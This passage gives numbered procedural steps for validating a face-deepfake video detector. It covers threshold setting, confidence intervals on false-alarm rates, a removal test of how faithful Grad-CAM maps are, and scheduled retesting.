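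5. Fix the threshold on one set of local videos and measure both error rates on another, with no people or source clips in common. Suppose the limit is 2 per cent of real videos flagged. If the detector flags 10 of 1,000, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent and it passes. If it flags 15, the interval reaches 2.5 per cent and it fails, even though the measured rate is 1.5. Stop if the upper end of the false-alarm interval or the lower end of the catch-rate interval is outside its limit.

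A small test set cannot show that a detector meets a strict limit on false alarms. With the 140 real videos in the FF++ test set, seven false alarms give a rate of 5 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 2.4 to 10 per cent. Even with no false alarms, a test needs at least 299 real videos to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. Several clips of one person provide less evidence than the same number of clips of different people, so the tester should resample by person when calculating intervals.

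6. Check the faithfulness of the maps with a removal test on recent videos, including ones the detector got wrong. The Grad-CAM maps of Ahmad and colleagues plausibly highlighted the mouth, eyes and chin, yet the detector could not separate real from fake on DFDM. Withhold the maps from reviewers if they predict the effect of removing patches no better than random maps do. Stop the detector itself if the test shows that its verdicts depend on a background, a caption or another shortcut.

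7. Set a date for repeating the test and name the person responsible. There is little evidence on how fast a face-deepfake detector loses accuracy, so three months is a cautious starting point, not a measured lifetime. The operator should retest sooner if the vendor changes the model, a platform changes its encoding or reviewers find a new kind of fake. Do not deploy a detector without a retest date, and suspend it if the date passes without a new result.
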